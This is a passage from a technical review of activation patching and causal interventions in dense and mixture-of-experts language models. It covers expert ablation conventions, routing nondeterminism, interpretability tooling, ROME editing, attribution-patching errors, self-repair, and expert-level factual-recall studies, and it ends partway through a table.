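If the other gate weights are left alone, removing an expert changes the routed output by exactly −gE(h), which measures what the expert contributed. The contributions of all selected experts add up to the routed output. Lu and colleagues removed experts this way, without renormalising the gate weights or replacing them with other experts. They point out that their results therefore don't show what would happen if the model could reroute the token.

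Renormalising measures something else. If the gate weights sum to one, then removing an expert with gate weight g and output E changes the layer's output y by

g(y − E) / (1 − g)

Renormalised removal drops an expert and rescales the remaining gate weights to their usual total, so the layer's output doesn't shrink merely because one term is missing. It therefore measures how much an expert's output differs from that of the others selected with it. An expert whose output equals the combined output would show no effect, even if it supplied most of that output.

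Admitting the next expert tests whether the model can do without the removed one, for example after pruning. In the table it can, since the output hardly changes even though expert 1 supplied 2.92 of the original 3.46. A small effect under this convention is therefore evidence that a substitute exists, not that the removed expert contributed little.

In a model such as OLMoE, which applies the softmax before selecting experts, the experimenter must also choose whether to block an expert before or after the softmax. With the same logits and expert outputs, OLMoE's layer output would be 3.05 with no expert blocked. Blocking expert 1 at either point brings in expert 3, but the resulting outputs differ. Setting expert 1's logit to minus infinity before the softmax raises the other gate weights and gives 3.29. Excluding expert 1 after the softmax leaves those weights unchanged and gives 1.17.

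A simple way to remove an expert is to set its weights to zero, as in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026). The router still selects the expert and gives it a gate weight, but the expert outputs zero and the other experts' gate weights aren't renormalised. This affects every token routed to the expert, whereas Lu and colleagues intervened only at the last position of the prompt. Results from the two procedures therefore aren't directly comparable, even though neither renormalises the gate weights.

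### Experts that change without an edit

Rounding differences alone can change which experts process a token, as Ma and colleagues found when they compared two programs. The rounding can depend on the GPU routine, which can depend on how many prompts are in the batch. If a clean prompt runs alone and its edited version runs in a batch of 32, the difference in batch size could therefore change some experts by itself.

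The *Special Cases* page for TransformerLens, an interpretability library, reports that the logits of the library's half-precision Mixtral differed from those of the default implementation by an error with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The page advises users to raise the numerical precision and skip weight preprocessing, which rewrites the weights in a mathematically equivalent form that is easier to analyse, because the rewritten model rounds differently.

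The best control is an edit that does nothing, such as adding a zero vector or patching a component with its own value, run with the same code, precision and batch as the real edit. When Caruzzo and colleagues multiplied the shared experts' output by 1, they reproduced the baseline exactly. If the selected experts change under this control, the experimenter should report how many, alongside the number for the real edit.

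The count has to compare the selected experts token by token. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, use a coarser score. For each layer, they calculate the share of a response's selections that went to each expert, take the total variation distance between the two runs, and average over layers. If one token moves from expert 7 to expert 8 and another moves the opposite way, the shares stay the same and the score is zero. This is acceptable for finding responses with large shifts, which is their purpose. Comparing the models' predictions can't replace the count either because, as Jin and colleagues show, two experts with equal gate weights and equal outputs on a token can swap without changing its probabilities.

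### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Most experience with replaying routes comes from reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another computes the weight update from them. If the second program selects different experts, it updates experts that had no part in the answer. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) notes that the weights may also have changed since the model generated the answer, which is another source of mismatch. Fine-tuning changes the weights too, so the same caution applies to replaying a base model's routes in a fine-tuned version.

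Replay reduces the mismatch. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, it made tokens with large probability differences about as rare as in a dense model, but reduced speed by 3.45%. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports that replay reduced the mismatch between log-probabilities on Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), replay was the most important MoE-specific change for stable training. The report discusses routers that choose a single expert, where a changed choice replaces the entire routed output.

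Replaying routes doesn't remove all the mismatch, because the experts' inputs still differ by rounding error. Experimenters who fix the routes should still run the do-nothing control.

It is less clear whether replay improves training. In the *Relax* experiment, rewards followed the same course with and without it. The Miles developers left it off in their largest reported run, arguing that other sources of mismatch may limit its benefit when generation and training overlap. Jin and colleagues object that replay withholds gradient from the experts that the current router would select. They instead discard the responses whose routes changed most and correct for changed token probabilities. In overlapping training, this combination scored 4.5 points higher than replay on two mathematics competitions and 5.5 points higher than the probability correction alone. Only the second comparison isolates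 the effect of discarding responses. These objections do not apply to intervention experiments, where no weights change and the aim is to keep the routes fixed.

### What current tools support

Among the common tools, TransformerLens provides the most specific information about MoE models. Larson explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that, since version 3.0, the tool wraps a model's original Hugging Face implementation instead of reimplementing it. The supported families include Mixtral, Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek. At its release in April 2026, version 3.0 did not support quantised models or models spread over several GPUs, but Larson planned to add both within about three months.

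TransformerLens' *generalized_components.moe module* wraps an MoE layer as one unit, with hooks for its input, output and router scores. These are enough to patch a whole MoE layer, but the module lists no hooks for single experts or their neurons. The layer returns the router scores with its output, after the experts have run, so changing the scores at that hook would not reroute the token. According to the *supported_architectures.qwen3_moe module*, Qwen3's MoE models store all experts' weights in shared three-dimensional tensors, so there is no separate object per expert to hook. That module also can't load variants that have some dense layers.

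Code written for dense models can give wrong results on MoE models without raising an error. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `mlp.hook_pre` as a vector with one entry per neuron. In the MoE module, `hook_pre` is another name for the layer's input and `hook_post` for its output. A script that uses those names to read neuron activations would get dimensions of the layer's input or output instead. Checking the vector's length would reveal the mistake.

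The library nnsight is more general. It can wrap any PyTorch model and lets users read and overwrite the output of any module, or values inside a module's forward code. Its README for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, has no instructions specific to MoE, but a user should be able to overwrite the selected experts or gate weights wherever the model's Python code computes them as ordinary values. Users cannot access intermediate results inside a fused kernel.

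CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues present in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), automates the search for the components behind a behaviour. It works at two levels, neither of which is the expert: whole attention heads and feed-forward sublayers, or the neurons within them. The toolkit builds on TransformerLens 2.18, with support for version 3 planned. Its recommended method estimates patching effects from gradients, which can miss the jumps that occur when an edit changes which experts are selected.

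Researchers will therefore probably have to write some code themselves for experiments on single experts. One option is to replace the MoE layer's forward function with a plain loop that computes the logits, selects the experts, runs them one at a time and adds up their gated outputs. If the function also accepts a list of experts and gate weights as input, the same code can record routes, replay them and perform each kind of removal. It will be slower than a fused kernel. Its output on unedited prompts also has to match the original layer's before the results of edited runs can be trusted.

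## Activation patching and causal tracing in dense models

Activation patching experiments are simpler to set up in a dense model than in an MoE model because there are no routes to record. The experimenter still has to choose the prompts, the component to patch and the way to measure the effect, and each choice can change the result.

### The procedure

The usual experiment needs two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.

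1. Run the model on the first prompt (the clean prompt) and save its activations. It should predict "Paris".
2. Run it on the second prompt (the corrupted prompt). It should predict "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation at one position with the value saved in step 1.
4. Measure how far the output moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

A single patch provides little information, so researchers normally repeat steps 3 and 4 across layers, positions and many prompt pairs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, describes this process.

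A common measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect of a patch is

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the effect is 3.5/7 = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference from the corrupted run, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

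### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching can only find components that respond differently to the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds those that handle the language. Neither would find a component that makes the model answer with a place, because both prompts in each pair call for a place.

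Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens instead of swapping those tokens for others. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The effect of patching feed-forward layers peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Noise gave peaks two to five times as high on these prompts, however many adjacent layers they patched together. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters, they found sharper peaks with swapped tokens.

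Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, they give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attend to it just as strongly. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the names. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally direct the name movers. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap (an effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

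Both papers therefore recommend swapping tokens. Experimenters can still add noise when no similar word of the same token length exists, but the result depends heavily on how much they add.

The choice of which tokens to corrupt also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching found at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names, almost every variant of the method found all three.

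Patching results can also depend on the range of prompts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, and patched the connections in Gemma-2-2B separately for each group. The groups fell into about five families with similar rankings of the connections. For example, problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number. All 64 groups merged into one under a looser similarity threshold, so the families probably share some components. Even so, a result from two-digit sums may not describe how the model adds in general.

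### Restoring or corrupting

The steps above restore clean activations in a corrupted run, which is called denoising. It tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The reverse, noising, puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give different answers. Suppose that component C produces the right answer from the outputs of A and B:

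| | Denoising A or B alone | Noising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| C needs only one of them | Restores the answer | No effect |

An experimenter would miss A and B in the first row by only restoring activations, and in the second row by only corrupting them.

Denoising a late component alone can also restore the answer, even when the answer depends on earlier components. The restored activation comes from the clean run, so it already includes the effects of those earlier components.

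### Choosing what to patch

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads or neurons where the large units show an effect.

If single layers have weak effects, researchers sometimes patch several adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. A peak from a ten-layer window therefore doesn't show that the layer at the window's centre is important. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

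### Choosing a metric

Both papers prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. Components add to the logits, so a given contribution changes the logit difference by about the same amount regardless of what the other components contribute. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 27% to 73%.

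Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, that name had a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They found both heads when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

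The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely breaks the model moves the two logits closer together. In the earlier example, a patch that made all logits equal would give a difference of 0 and an effect of 3/7 = 0.43, even though it restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately exposes this. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since they take almost no compute once the model has run.

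### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Much of this advice responds to an influential early experiment. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They took 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the subject's embeddings. They then restored clean activations and measured the probability of the correct answer.

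The noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

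In a second test, Meng and colleagues restored the clean residual stream while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. The early states therefore seem to matter because the middle feed-forward layers process them. They concluded that these layers look up the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

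How important the last subject token appears depends partly on the metric. Zhang and Nanda found that when they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original experiment, the effects at the last subject token added up to 1.74 times those at the subject's middle tokens. When they measured the logit difference instead, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect.

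### Editing a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing facts in the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), edits W, the last weight matrix of one feed-forward layer. The columns of W are the neurons' output vectors. ROME treats W as a memory that maps a key (the layer's neuron activations) to a value (the layer's output).

To find the key k\*, ROME runs the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activations at the name's last token. To find the value v\*, it searches for a layer output that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". It then updates the matrix:

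W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records which neuron activations tend to occur together. The update uses C to change the layer's output for other keys as little as possible.

They tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. The table gives the share of cases in which the edited model preferred the desired answer. For similar subjects, the desired answer is the original, true one.

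| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Of the methods Meng and colleagues tested, only ROME extended the new fact to paraphrases without changing many facts about similar subjects. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. The team took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

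### Whether localisation helps editing

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each with ROME at nine different layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with large tracing effects.

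They found no such relationship. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing may have had little variation to explain. They repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variance. Tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. It helped most when the edit imitated causal tracing by training the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject.

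Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what many other layers contribute. This fits part of Meng and colleagues' original hypothesis, the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with showing the importance of the last subject token, where ROME does work better on average. But tracing doesn't show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

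Later work extended the doubt to localisation claims that rest on a successful edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make the dense model Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they chose the heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers and added a simple vector to each. This worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads. But when they optimised the edits by training, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training all the heads. When they edited single heads picked at random, 5 of the 24 they tried matched that result, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true from false answers.

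This is one behaviour in one model, but it shows that a successful edit needs a control when it is cited as evidence of localisation. Researchers should also edit random locations and optimise those edits just as hard.

According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching shows where information takes effect during a run, but finding the weights it comes from requires intervening on the weights. Some users of ROME now skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, applied ROME at the default layer of an editing toolkit. Judging by Hase and colleagues' results, tracing each statement first would probably not have helped.

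### Path patching

Patching a component changes the input to every later component. If patching head A changes the answer, A may act through a later head B, or it may write to the output directly while B only amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

Path patching distinguishes them by changing the input to only one later component, B. Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can do this by adding Δ′ − Δ, the difference between A's updates in the two runs, to B's input. The experimenter then inserts B's new output into the run and lets the later layers respond. If the answer changes, A acts through B. Adding the difference only to the final vector, just before the unembedding, measures A's direct effect.

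Path patching takes a lot of compute because models have so many connections. Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000, by Sun's count. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend path patching as a last step, once ordinary patching has narrowed down the components.

### Attribution patching

Ordinary patching is also expensive when there are many components, since it takes one run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If a is a component's activation in the run under study, a′ its value in the other run and M the metric, then

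estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇ₐM

Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradient for every component. The same idea works for connections between components. Seth and colleagues' version, edge attribution patching, uses the gradient at the receiving component's input.

The estimate assumes the metric follows a straight line between a and a′. Suppose a later attention head gives the right token a share of its attention equal to the logistic function of a, and adds five times this share to the logit difference. If a is −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the clean run, the share rises from 5% to 50% and the logit difference rises by 2.26. But the logit difference curve is almost flat at −3, with a slope of 0.226, so attribution patching predicts a rise of only 3 × 0.226 = 0.68.

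*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines where such errors come from. Earlier corrections had focused on the curvature of the patched component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network after the patch was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the component's own curvature. Correcting for the component's own curvature left errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

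Their remedy is to add the second-order term of the Taylor series. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of M, the estimate becomes

δ · ∇ₐM + ½ δᵀHδ

A second backward pass computes the product Hδ without building H, which would be huge. For large patches, the method divides the path from a to a′ into several steps and corrects each one. In the attention example, one correction raises the estimate from 0.68 to 1.60, and two steps give 2.22, close to the true value of 2.26.

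They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with John and Mary.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
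| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction worked well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual prompts, where the corruption was a random token, five steps still left errors of 32 to 64% across the five models tested. For factual recall, attribution patching is at best a way to choose which components to patch exactly.

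The correction also needs its own backward passes for each component, which reduces the speed advantage. Zhang and Wang propose selecting the components that need correcting with a reliability score, |δᵀHδ| divided by twice the size of the first-order estimate. In the attention example, the score is 1.36, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. However, computing the score requires computing the correction term first, so the score seems more useful for deciding where to use extra steps.

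Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct the estimates without second derivatives. On a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign, so their method patches a small sample of components exactly and adds the median error to the estimates that remain unchecked. It uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer, its average error over all neurons in a layer was 17 to 26% lower in Gemma-2-9B and 14 to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B than when the same computing time was used only to patch the components with the largest estimates. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was less reliable. It cut the error of average effects by 75 to 79% on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B.

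Both papers tested dense models. Zhang and Wang's error bound assumes that the metric is smooth all the way from a to a′, so it doesn't cover the jumps that occur when a patch to an MoE model changes which experts run. Taking more steps wouldn't remove these jumps.

### Self-repair

Even exact patching and ablation can understate a component's importance, because later layers may compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter dense model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each layer, they computed its output's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced the output with values from other prompts and measured the total change in that logit.

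For most layers and prompts, the total change was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

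Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%. At that rate, ablating a component that directly adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour for single attention heads. In Pythia-1B it affected many heads, even in the last layer, though the repair was incomplete. No attention or feed-forward layer follows the heads in the last layer, so the final normalisation must compensate for their loss by rescaling what is left of the sum.

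Reporting the direct effect next to the ablation effect reveals self-repair. An experimenter can also hold later components at their original values, as path patching does. In an MoE model, fixed routing isn't enough to prevent self-repair, because attention heads and the recorded experts can still compensate.

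## Activation patching in mixture-of-experts models

An experimenter can patch a whole MoE layer like a dense feed-forward layer, by overwriting its output with the output from another run. But that output is the sum of several experts' outputs, so a successful patch doesn't show whether the effect came from one expert or from all of them together. Lu and colleagues designed their study of factual recall to distinguish these possibilities.

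### Restoring a layer, then an expert

Lu and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, a set of factual statements that Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME. Each prompt has a true answer and a false one (the foil), both a single token long. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", these are "Virginia" and "Milan". The metric is the logit difference (LD) between the two answers. Lu and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model preferred the true answer by at least 1 logit and noise in the subject's embeddings reduced this preference by at least 0.5. They collected 256 facts per model, using 128 (the discovery facts) to choose a layer and an expert and the other 128 (the validation facts) to test that choice.

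In the first stage, they replaced one MoE layer's output at the last position of the noised run with its clean value, and measured

rescue = LD_patched − LD_noised

They repeated this for every MoE layer and chose the one with the highest average rescue on the discovery facts.

The second stage splits that layer's output by expert. Each expert's contribution is its output times its gate weight:

c_e = g_e E_e(h)

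The patch for expert e is the clean contribution minus the noised one, and they added it to the layer's output in the noised run:

δ_e = c_e(clean) − c_e(noised)

This calculation uses the experts and gate weights from each run, which fixes routing only within the patched layer. The procedure doesn't freeze the later routers, so the patch could presumably still change their outputs.

Lu and colleagues chose the expert with the highest average rescue among those that ran on at least 64 of the 128 clean discovery prompts. This threshold rules out experts that helped on one or two prompts by luck. Choosing by routing frequency alone would have been unreliable, since Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found that no routing statistic they tried predicted which experts mattered in three other MoE models.

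Even a high rescue might only show that any active expert would have helped. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the chosen expert with others that the router had selected in the same layer on the same clean prompt:

specificity = rescue of the chosen expert − average rescue of the control experts

The table gives their results on the validation facts, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
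|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Layer rescue | +0.901 (0.752 to 1.053) | +0.457 (0.331 to 0.579) |
| Chosen expert | 69 | 6 |
| Expert rescue | +0.463 (0.344 to 0.590) | +0.099 (0.018 to 0.175) |
| Specificity | +0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |

### A partial role for one expert in Qwen3

In Qwen3, expert 69 supplied about half of layer 44's rescue and did far better than its neighbours, but this might only reflect a large gate weight or a long output vector. Lu and colleagues tested the first explanation on 116 prompts by comparing expert 69 with the active expert whose gate weight was closest. Expert 69 rescued 0.513 and the matched expert 0.054. To test the second, they shortened the longer of the two patch vectors to the length of the other. Expert 69's advantage fell from 0.459 to 0.188, so vector length accounts for more than half of the advantage, but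 direction also matters.

They also gave each prompt the patch vector from a different fact. This shuffled patch had an average rescue of −0.032, so the vector carries information about the particular fact and doesn't just make true answers more likely. The expert's rescue was largest for places, averaging +1.24 for administrative regions and +1.07 for countries, but only +0.02 for genres, although each average covers just six or seven prompts.

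Lu and colleagues varied the division of facts into discovery and validation sets and the minimum number of prompts, and expert 69 ranked first in all 25 combinations.

However, its effect is small compared with the damage from the noise, which lowered the logit difference by about 5.7 on average. Patching layer 44 restored about 16% of that loss, and patching expert 69 restored about 8%. The expert's share stayed close to 8% at all four noise levels tested. The patch raised the true answer's probability on 67% of prompts but never made it the model's top prediction. Expert 69 was the most helpful active expert on 53 of 115 prompts.

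### A pair of experts in Mixtral

Mixtral's layer 19 is in a broad band of middle layers with similar effects, and layer 21 did slightly better on the validation facts (+0.496). Expert 6 rescued less than its controls. Mixtral runs two experts per token, so when expert 6 is active, its only possible control is the other active expert, and the two experts' specificity values are equal and opposite.

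Much of the negative result comes from prompts where expert 6 did not run in the clean pass. Its specificity averaged −0.175 over all 128 prompts, but −0.081 on the 83 where it did run. The other 45 prompts therefore account for about 70% of the total shortfall. On those prompts, Lu and colleagues compared an expert the clean run hadn't used with one that it had. The result is still evidence against expert 6 being special, but it is weaker than it appears from the overall average.

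Restoring both of the clean run's experts gave a rescue of +0.461, almost exactly the same as restoring the whole layer. This match is nearly guaranteed, because the layer's output is the sum of its experts' contributions. To test whether the pair was distinctive, Lu and colleagues compared it with eight randomly chosen pairs from the same layer. Its rescue was 0.303 higher than the average for those pairs.

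That baseline is easy to beat. On 58 prompts, the clean and noised runs selected the same two experts, so 15 of the 27 alternative pairs contained only experts that neither run had used, and patching them had no effect. A stricter comparison used only the 70 prompts where the selected pairs differed, with alternatives drawn from experts that at least one run had selected. The clean pair still beat the average alternative by 0.176. The Mixtral results are therefore evidence for an effect of the routed pair, but not of any single expert.

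Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 small experts may have narrower roles than Mixtral's eight large ones. They can't test this because the two models also differ in training data, tokeniser and number of active experts. They also had no dense model for comparison.

They also patched only the last position of the prompt. Meng and colleagues had traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL to the middle layers at the subject's last token. Expert 69 acts at the end of the prompt, four layers from the top of Qwen3, so it seems more likely to help form the prediction than to recall the fact. To test recall, an experimenter would have to patch experts at the subject's last token. Swapping the subject would also be a better way to corrupt prompts than adding noise, which may send tokens to experts that no ordinary prompt would reach.

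### Experts that only one run selected

Swapping the subject of the prompt wouldn't keep the same experts active in both runs. Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts to activate particular OLMoE experts, then checked each expert on prompts written for other experts in its layer. In 80% of cases, the router didn't select the expert at all.

If only the clean run selected an expert, the corrupted run has an input h and a router logit for that expert, but no output E(h) or gate weight. The experimenter has to supply the missing values, and each way of doing so measures something different.

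The earlier worked example shows how much this matters, with its original input as the clean run and the input with v added as the corrupted run. The clean run selected experts 1 and 2, and the layer's output was 2.76. The corrupted run selected experts 1 and 3, and the output was 1.30. Expert 2 ran only in the clean run, where it contributed 0.378 × 4 = 1.51.

| Change to the corrupted run | Effect on layer output | What it measures |
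|---|---|---|
| Add expert 2's clean contribution, counting its missing one as zero | +1.51 | The expert's presence and its content together |
| Add expert 2's clean contribution minus the one it would make on the corrupted input at the same gate weight | −0.76 | The change in content alone |
| Use the clean run's experts and gate weights on the corrupted input | +2.83 | The change of route alone |
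| Restore the contributions of all experts that either run selected | +1.45 | The whole layer |

The first two rows concern the same expert but have opposite signs. Expert 2 would have contributed 0.378 × 6 = 2.27 on the corrupted input, more than it did on the clean one. Replacing the corrupted-input value with the clean value is therefore a reduction, and the first effect is positive only because the patch adds an expert that was absent from the corrupted run.

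Lu and colleagues use the first method. It needs no invented values, and the patches for all the experts add up to the patch for the whole layer. But a large effect may come entirely from the router's choice. The second method removes that ambiguity, but it relies on an expert output that the model never computed, and training may not have prepared the expert for such inputs. The experimenter must also choose the gate weight, and could replace the clean weight with the weight the expert would get if it took the place of the last selected expert in the corrupted run.

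Experimenters can also keep only the prompts on which both runs selected the expert, so that both values exist. The result then covers only prompts where the corruption left the expert's selection unchanged, which are probably the prompts it disturbed least.

### Patching the router's scores

The router computes a logit for every expert on every input, so router logits can be patched without making up missing values. The model then selects experts from the patched logits as usual. Du and colleagues patched router logits in their study of mathematical solutions. This shifted the model's judgement, but the shift rarely depended on whether the logits came from a correct or a faulty solution.

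Their controls are useful for any experiment of this kind. Replacing the logits in a single layer changed the selected experts in 35 to 93% of cases, depending on the model, so the weak effects weren't due to a failure to reroute. Replacing them in all layers over the whole solution step reversed 6 to 23% of the model's verdicts, compared with 3 to 11% for random changes of the same size. But logits from a different problem reversed even more, 7 to 35%. Without this last control, an experimenter might have concluded that the logits carried the answer from one solution to the other.

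Patching the output of one MoE layer had a slightly larger effect than patching its router logits. Du and colleagues took activations from faulty and correct solutions to another problem, inserted them into the same prompt at its last step token, and compared the effects. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, activations from the faulty solution moved the verdict further towards "incorrect" than those from the correct solution, by about 0.66 (in log-probability per token) when they patched the residual stream, by 0.05 when they patched the MoE output, and by no measurable amount when they patched the router logits. The larger effect of the residual stream is unsurprising because it also contains the outputs of earlier layers. Comparing the router logits with the MoE output is fairer, since patching either changes only one layer's update.

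"MoE output" means different things in different models. In models with shared experts, Du and colleagues replaced only the sum of the routed experts' outputs and kept the shared experts' output from the run being patched. Someone who patched the whole layer in such a model would also transfer the shared experts' output, so they couldn't attribute the effect to the routed experts.

### What gradients miss at routing boundaries

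Testing every expert exactly takes many runs, which makes attribution patching, with its gradient-based estimates, attractive. For an MoE layer's output y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(h), the derivative with respect to the input has two parts:

∂y/∂h = Σᵢ gᵢ ∂Eᵢ/∂h + Σᵢ Eᵢ(h) ∂gᵢ/∂h

Both sums run over the selected experts only. The first covers the change in what these experts compute, and the second covers the change in their gate weights. The formula does not cover cases where one expert replaces another.

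The gate convention makes some difference. In Mixtral, the softmax includes only the selected logits, so the gradient with respect to any other logit is exactly zero. In OLMoE, the softmax includes all of them, and the gradient with respect to an unselected logit zⱼ is

∂gᵢ/∂zⱼ = −gᵢgⱼ

Here gⱼ is the softmax weight of the unselected expert j. The gradient accounts for how a higher score for expert j would shrink the selected experts' weights. But it doesn't include Eⱼ(h), the output that expert j would add if the router selected it, because the model never computed that output.

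One common remedy for poor gradient estimates is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this helps when the metric is locally flat, so that the gradient at a single point underestimates the effect. It doesn't help with routing. If s runs from 0 to 1 along the path between the inputs, the total change in the output is

y(1) − y(0) = ∫ (dy/ds) ds + Σ jumps

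Averaging gradients approximates the integral and leaves out the jumps, however many points it uses. In the worked example, where v pushes out expert 2 in favour of expert 3, the numbers are:

| | Change in layer output |
|---|---|
| Estimate from the gradient at the start | +0.91 |
| Integral of the gradient along the path | +0.79 |
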